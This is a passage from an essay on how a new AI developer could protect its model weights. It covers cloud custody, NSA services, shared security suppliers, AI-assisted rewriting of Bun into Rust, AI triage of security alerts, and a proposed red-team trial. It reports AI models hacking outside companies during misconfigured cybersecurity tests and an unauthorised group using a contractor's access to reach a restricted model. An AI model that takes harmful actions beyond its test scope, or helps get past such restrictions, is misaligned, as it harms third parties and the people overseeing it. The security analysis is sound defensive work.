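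A cloud customer normally still decides who has access to what, and an employee with too much access can copy weights out of even a well-guarded building. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, so an entrant that rents from them stores its most valuable property, the weights, with a competitor. An ordinary commercial site probably doesn't follow the draft SL5 standard's rules about custodians and escorts.

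### The NSA's free services

The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or access to the Pentagon's non-public information. The NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024) lists three steps for enrolling: contact the agency through its website, confirm eligibility and sign an agreement. The steps don't include getting a security clearance. An entrant that sold the Pentagon a small unclassified product could therefore enrol long before it found a sponsor for a facility clearance.

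The services are intended for small companies. MeriTalk quotes Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work with defence contractors, as saying that 70 percent of those contractors are small businesses and that nobody can expect such a company to hold off China alone. NSA (2024) reported that businesses were signing up in growing numbers. bwtech, a business park at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, promotes the services to its start-ups that work for the Pentagon.

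The agency filters employees' internet connections to block addresses known to be malicious. It also scans the client's internet-facing systems for flaws, runs automated attacks inside the client's network, and shares unpublished intelligence about threats to defence contractors.

These services would spare an entrant some routine work, but they don't amount to a defence against states. The NSA says they are meant to protect sensitive but unclassified information. By 2024 the filter had blocked four billion connections, of which about 140 million, or 3.5 percent, matched warning signs supplied by the NSA. An entrant could probably buy a commercial filter that catches most of the rest. The 3.5 percent may include the addresses that matter most against states, but no filter of this kind would have stopped the SolarWinds intruders before somebody discovered which addresses they were using. None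 of the four services would help catch a spy on the staff.

A company without defence work can still read what the government publishes. NSA (2026) announced ten practices for handling models that take harmful actions outside their instructions during testing, and urged every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them. In September 2026, US agencies warned that six Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies advised developers to look for unusual accounts and prompts and to share more intelligence with one another.

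An entrant may struggle to follow that last piece of advice without access to the Frontier Model Forum's private channel. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), a written testimony, urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. That would probably be quicker, but it would help entrants only if they were admitted.

### Errors that reach several clients

When a supplier serves several AI developers, one attack on it or one mistake by it can affect them all. In August 2026 Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and blamed an error by the testing firm Irregular that gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google had confirmed a similar incident, in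 which its Gemini model hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. The report also linked Irregular to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nobody stole weights in the Meta and Google incidents. A developer that ran its own tests could also leave a connection open, but the mistake would affect only its own models. The clients also had some responsibility, and an entrant that hires a tester still needs someone to watch the test. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not watched their models in real time.

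Contractors can also let outsiders in. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that this happened on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the group got past a restriction that Anthropic considered important. Keeping work in-house does not guarantee security either, since in March a wrongly configured publishing system at Anthropic itself revealed information about the same model.

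Clients of a shared security supplier may accept a risk that worries a government. Suppose five entrants each have an independent 5 percent chance a year of having their model weights stolen. A shared supplier lowers that to 2 percent but adds a 1 percent chance that a spy gets in through the supplier and reaches all five. Each entrant's risk falls to about 3 percent, so each has good reason to use the supplier. But the chance that all five have their weights stolen in the same year rises from about one in three million (0.05⁵) to at least one in a hundred.

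Entrants can reduce the risk of using an outside security supplier by giving it activity records but no way to reach the model weights, and by approving each investigator's access for only a few days at a time. These limits also slow the supplier's work, which matters most during an attack.

### The rewriting of Bun

AI tools have made the clearest progress in repairing software. Attackers often exploit memory errors, such as when a program keeps using memory it has already released. The programming language Rust prevents most of these errors, because code that contains one usually won't compile. Companies have known this for years but have kept their old software because rewriting it by hand takes too long.

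In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust. The old program had 535,496 lines (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The job took 11 days, and the computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern in Bun's old language, Zig, into Rust. He tried the rules on three files before applying them to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others checked it for mistakes without access to the first one's reasoning. When an error kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting each file by hand. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can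 we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full draft took about two days and didn't compile, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours. The remaining days were spent mostly on getting Bun's tests to pass.

A year of work by three engineers is about a hundred times as much labour as 11 days of supervision by one. The real saving was smaller, because the team kept doing security reviews and repairs after the 11 days, and Anthropic first shipped the new version inside its own coding product about five weeks after the rewrite was complete. The three engineer-years are Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used.

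Even a much smaller saving would matter to an entrant. By the earlier estimate, an entrant's 20 engineers would need almost two years to do work on the scale of Anthropic's 2026 security effort. If AI tools cut the labour by a factor of ten, the engineers could finish in a little over two months.

Bun was an unusually good case for automation. Its tests made more than a million checks and were written in a different language from either version, so they worked on both. In a guide to such projects, Anthropic (2026) advises engineers to have a reliable test before they start and to confirm that it rejects deliberately broken code. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's experimental product group, had no complete test suite for a similar project, so he had Claude compare the old and new programs in seven realistic situations.

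The new program passed its tests, but Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. In one, an instruction that always ran in Zig was missing from the finished Rust program because it was inside a type of debugging check that Rust leaves out. This caused a minor fault in a development tool. If the missing instruction had recorded who opened a file of model weights, the company might have noticed the gap only after a theft.

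About 4 percent of the new code is in sections where the compiler doesn't enforce Rust's memory rules. A human expert could start by closely examining those lines, about 27,000 of the 780,000 total. She would still have to consider the older C and C++ libraries that Bun uses.

Hunting for a spy in a network is harder to automate than repairing a program because there is no equivalent of Bun's test suite to show whether the work succeeded. A network with no signs of intrusion may be safe, or it may contain an intruder nobody has found.

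### How OpenAI uses its models for defence

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI models check almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. Other models review new code and search OpenAI's systems for routes an attacker could take. The company is connecting some alerts to automatic responses with fixed limits, but people still make the most consequential decisions.

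AI tools could save as much routine labour in reviewing security alerts as in the earlier example of screening outside data. If a model closed 9,500 of an entrant's 10,000 daily alerts, two or three people could check the remaining 500.

One of the 9,500 closed alerts could have come from a state intruder. Suppose an intruder sets off ten alerts and the model has a 90 percent chance of wrongly closing each one. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). But if the same disguise causes the same mistake every time, the chance is close to 90 percent. Brockman gives no error rate for OpenAI's system. An experienced hunter could estimate the error rate by re-examining a sample of closed alerts, so the entrant would need fewer analysts but would still want an experienced hunter.

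Brockman also had a model examine his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless by themselves, and fixing them took about an hour. He was only vaguely familiar with many of the settings it changed. Generalists can evidently get help with technical details they would once have asked an expert about. But a simple website is very different from a frontier developer's network, and small teams with AI agents got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2026, even though both companies had excellent tools.

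Both companies also hired far more counterintelligence staff in 2026 than in 2025. This suggests that the companies with the earliest access to the best models still see counterintelligence work that the models can't do. The threat also grew, however, so the tools may still have saved some labour.

### Faster attackers and restricted models

Attackers have similar AI tools. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence, as DiMolfetta reported. Joyce thinks attackers may have the initiative in the short term. Her group confirmed one case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, and she expects states have done the same without anyone noticing. She adds that attackers don't need the best model, because a weaker one can find flaws if they build suitable software around it.

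Defenders now have less time to react. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours in 2026. An entrant that used to install urgent fixes the next morning may now need either someone who can install them at night or a tool it trusts to change its systems unattended.

Brockman argues that AI may eventually favour defenders, because they can find flaws before releasing software and models may become able to prove mathematically that a program has certain security properties. An entrant is well placed to benefit, since it has little old code. But it would first have to survive a period in which attackers can search every supplier's older software for flaws.

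The companies that build the most capable models for cyber work limit who may use them. Meserole describes two programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, that give selected defenders access to such capabilities. OpenAI's programme offers vetted users versions of its models that refuse fewer security requests. One of these, GPT-5.4 Cyber, also received extra training in cybersecurity.

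An entrant would therefore have to ask a company it hopes to compete with for some of its best defensive tools. OpenAI encourages other organisations to apply, and it admitted Hugging Face soon after the July attack, but Hugging Face was not trying to build a better frontier model than OpenAI's. The tool would be of limited use unless the entrant let it read code and security records, which together reveal the entrant's weaknesses and perhaps its research methods. A contract can forbid the rival to look at this material, but the entrant can't easily check whether the rival complies.

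Governments can also interrupt access to AI tools, as the White House did when its limits cut off parts of the NSA from Anthropic's Mythos 5. A similar restriction would leave an entrant that had bought tools instead of hiring analysts without either.

An entrant can run an open model on its own machines, where no rival sees the data and nobody can switch it off. Hugging Face had already begun to contain the July attack and reconstruct it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact. Brockman says that open models with cyber capabilities trail the frontier by only a few months. That lag is tolerable for checking alerts, but it may be serious when an attacker has the newest model. Once the entrant has trained its own frontier model, it can use that instead, but it also needs protection during the months of training.

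### A comparison that would settle the question

Faster repairs and shorter alert queues don't show that a company can manage without specialists. A direct test would have teams of ordinary engineers and teams of specialists, each with and without AI tools, defend identical mock networks. Attackers skilled enough to imitate an intelligence service would get the same time and budget against each team, and some exercises would include an employee working for the attackers. The organisers would record how often each team caught the attackers before they copied the model weights, and how often it disrupted innocent people's work.

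| | Engineers alone | Engineers with tools | Specialists alone | Specialists with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught if tools replace specialists | 20% | 70% | 60% | 72% |
| Attacks caught if tools make specialists more valuable | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% |

These percentages are invented to show how to read the result. In both cases tools at least double the engineers' success rate, so a trial that tested only engineers would look encouraging either way. An entrant needs to know the gap between engineers and specialists once both have tools. It shrinks from 40 points to two if tools replace specialists, and grows to 50 if tools make specialists more valuable. In the second case incumbents would have a reason to pay specialists even more, and the shortage would get worse.

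The trial would need many exercises. If each team faced 20 attacks, and specialists caught 16 while engineers caught 12, the difference could easily be luck. With 100 attacks each, a result of 80 against 60 would be hard to attribute to luck. Human testers of that quality are also scarce, but AI agents could run part of each attack. The mock SL5 data centres that Thiergart's team is building would be a natural place to hold the exercises.

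The same trial could include a fifth team of engineers with tools and an outside firm on call. Companies would share the firm, so to make the test fair, the organisers should sometimes attack several of its clients on the same day.
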